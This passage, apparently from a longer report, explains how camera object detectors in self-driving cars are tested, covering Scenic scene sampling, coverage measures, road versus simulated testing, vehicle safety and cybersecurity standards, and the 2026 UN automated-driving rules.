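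Scenic draws a value for each random quantity, checks the requirements, and starts again if the scene breaks one. It also rejects scenes in which cars overlap or stand off the road. These rejections change the distribution of scenes. On a narrow street, many positions 4 m to the side are off the road, so the second car ends up near the middle more often than the third line alone would put it there. To find the probability of an accepted scene, the tester divides its probability before rejection by the share of draws that Scenic accepts.

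One Scenic program can describe ordinary traffic and another a suspected cause of failure, and their distributions serve as p and q for importance sampling. A program is also short enough for an outside assessor to read and run. The assessor could draw new scenes from the same distribution, and the manufacturer can't have used those scenes for training. But Scenic contains no data about real traffic, and the figures of 8, 1 and 1 above are only as accurate as the weather records they come from.

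### How much of the domain has a test covered?

Coverage measures describe which parts of the parameter space were tested, whether or not the detector passed. Testers can use discrepancy, which the Halton sequence is designed to keep low, for continuous parameters, and can count the combinations of bands tested when parameters are divided into bands.

Suppose a test suite includes four kinds of weather, four light levels, five types of road, six types of object, five distances and three degrees of occlusion, which makes 7,200 combinations. Pairwise coverage is a weaker target that requires every pair of values from different parameters to appear together in at least one scene. There are 301 such pairs. Covering them takes at least 30 scenes, because six types of object at five distances make 30 pairs.

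Pairwise tests can catch failures like the one Zeng and colleagues found, where rotation had little effect until the colour changed too. But they can easily miss a failure that needs four conditions at once, such as the one described by one of the SqueezeDet rules.

Covering a combination doesn't show that the detector handles it well. By the formula above, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Bounding the rate at 1% in each of the 7,200 combinations would take about 300 scenes per combination, or 2.2 million in total. Testers can save work by weighting each combination by its share of traffic and testing the common ones most, but the detector may fail on the ones they leave out.

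Every coverage figure also depends on the list of parameters. If the list describes clothing only as dark or light, a test can reach full coverage without including the reflective strips that the Mazda CX-5 never slowed down for.

### Road miles and simulated scenes

The best argument for testing on real roads is that a list of test conditions may leave something out. Real roads include things that nobody thought to list, as often as they really occur, and the real camera records them. Testers also don't have to estimate p or worry that the detector missed an object because of badly rendered paint.

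The usual objection is that serious failures are too rare for this to work. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did the calculation for road deaths, using the US rate at the time of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. This is the 3/n rule with miles in place of scenes.

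Fleets are now much larger. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the US reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in less than a year. But these cars belong to different companies and run different software, and the public takes the risk while the evidence is being gathered. Miles driven before a company retrains its detector are also weaker evidence about the new version.

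Detectors miss objects far more often than cars kill people, so road driving can measure the miss rate much sooner than the death rate. This requires somebody to check the recordings for missed objects, because the car's own log won't contain them.

A road test also can't repeat an encounter with only the sun's position changed, and testers shouldn't send a pedestrian in front of a moving car to see whether it stops. Simulation is better for finding failures and identifying their causes, while road recordings are better for estimating how often the conditions occur and for discovering parameters missing from the list. Testers can confirm the most serious failures on a test track, using a dummy.

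### Standards for accidents and for attacks

Vehicle standards separate hazards by origin. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. A typical case is a detector that misses a cyclist against a low sun. The standard calls the low sun a triggering condition. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

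ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. A scene search turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, which engineers can then address. A random sample helps estimate the risk from those still unknown.

For deliberate attacks, the main standard is ISO/SAE 21434. Under it, engineers identify what an attacker might target and rate how serious the harm would be and how feasible each attack is. One method rates feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment the attacker would need. By this method, a printed patch rates as more feasible than pixel noise in a car's video stream, because it needs neither access to the car nor costly equipment.

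UN Regulation 155 makes cyber security a condition for approving new types of vehicle. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation's requirements as close to those of ISO/SAE 21434. The regulation became mandatory for new types of vehicle in Great Britain on 1 June 2026, according to the agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

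UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to assess every threat on a list, "as well as any other relevant risk", and to test its protections before approval. The authority also tests a sample of those protections on a vehicle, focusing on the highest risks. The list includes the main routes to a pixel attack, such as adding hardware that intercepts data inside the car. It also includes extracting proprietary software, which could give an attacker the detector's parameters. The list does not mention printed patterns or arranged scenes.

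ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full ISO standard. It covers safety requirements for machine-learned parts of a vehicle, the data used to train and test them, and monitoring them in use. Its scope includes retraining on discovered scenes and whether the test scenes are separate from the training data.

| Document | Source of the danger | Tests that fit |
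|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Limits of a working system | Scene search, random sampling, track and road tests |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | A deliberate attacker | Attempts to break into the car's data, pixel attacks through any access found, patch tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of a learned model | Checks of data coverage, stability under noise, retests after retraining |

### Who is responsible for a moved bin?

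Suppose five bins beside a crossing make a detector miss pedestrians. If residents put them there on collection day, the failure falls under ISO 21448. If someone arranges them the same way to cause this failure, it is an attack, even though the camera records the same picture.

It isn't clear that Regulation 155 covers this attack. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and the bins don't touch any component. But it defines a threat as any "potential cause of an unwanted incident", which could include a row of bins. The closest example on its list is a magnet that falsifies the reading of a gearbox sensor. The countermeasure listed for that example is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't help when nobody has accessed the car.

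In such cases, the regulation requires the manufacturer to find another suitable countermeasure. It suggests elsewhere that comparing data from different sources can help against manipulated sensor data. For the bins, this could mean checking the camera's detections against LiDAR.

The safety and security teams might each leave the bins to the other. A sensible division would give the safety team every ordinary-looking scene, because the detector needs the same repair whether or not someone arranged the scene deliberately. The security team would then identify which confirmed failures an outsider could set up. Even if such a failure is rare in traffic, that is no reason to leave it unrepaired, since anyone can move five bins in a few minutes without equipment.

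### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. It put the same technical requirements into two regulations. One, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The other, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the US, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition of approvals.

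The rules don't cover driver assistance, so they would not apply to Tesla's FSD (Supervised) as long as a driver has to supervise it.

Neither instrument prescribes a fixed set of tests. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describes the texts shortly before their adoption, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which an authority or assessor reviews. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads, and WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The manufacturer must also monitor the system's performance after it goes on sale.

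Leaving the tests open makes it harder for a manufacturer to design a car around them, a risk that Kidd and Spivey warned of with the standard pedestrian dummy. But it also lets the manufacturer choose scenes that its car will pass, so an assessor should ask for the parameter list, the distribution used for random sampling, the number of earlier attempts, and what happened to each failure that the search found.

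The human standard may also settle some cases that fall between safety and security. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with stickers on it and avoids a pedestrian even when there are bins nearby. A manufacturer whose car does worse would struggle to claim that the car meets the standard, whether or not somebody arranged the scene on purpose. The new rules are consistent with Regulation 155 on cyber security, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security.

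Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM gave about one month from adoption, but an official of the responsible UN working party told AFP that he expected January 2027. The suppliers' association CLEPA, in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), expected late 2026 or early 2027. The 1998 instrument also needs national action. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start adopting some or all of it, but may decline if it gives written notice of the reason.

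Much will depend on a guidance document about what evidence manufacturers should supply. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it as a draft due for review in September 2026. Without agreed guidance, two authorities could disagree about whether 3,000 random scenes without a failure are enough evidence.
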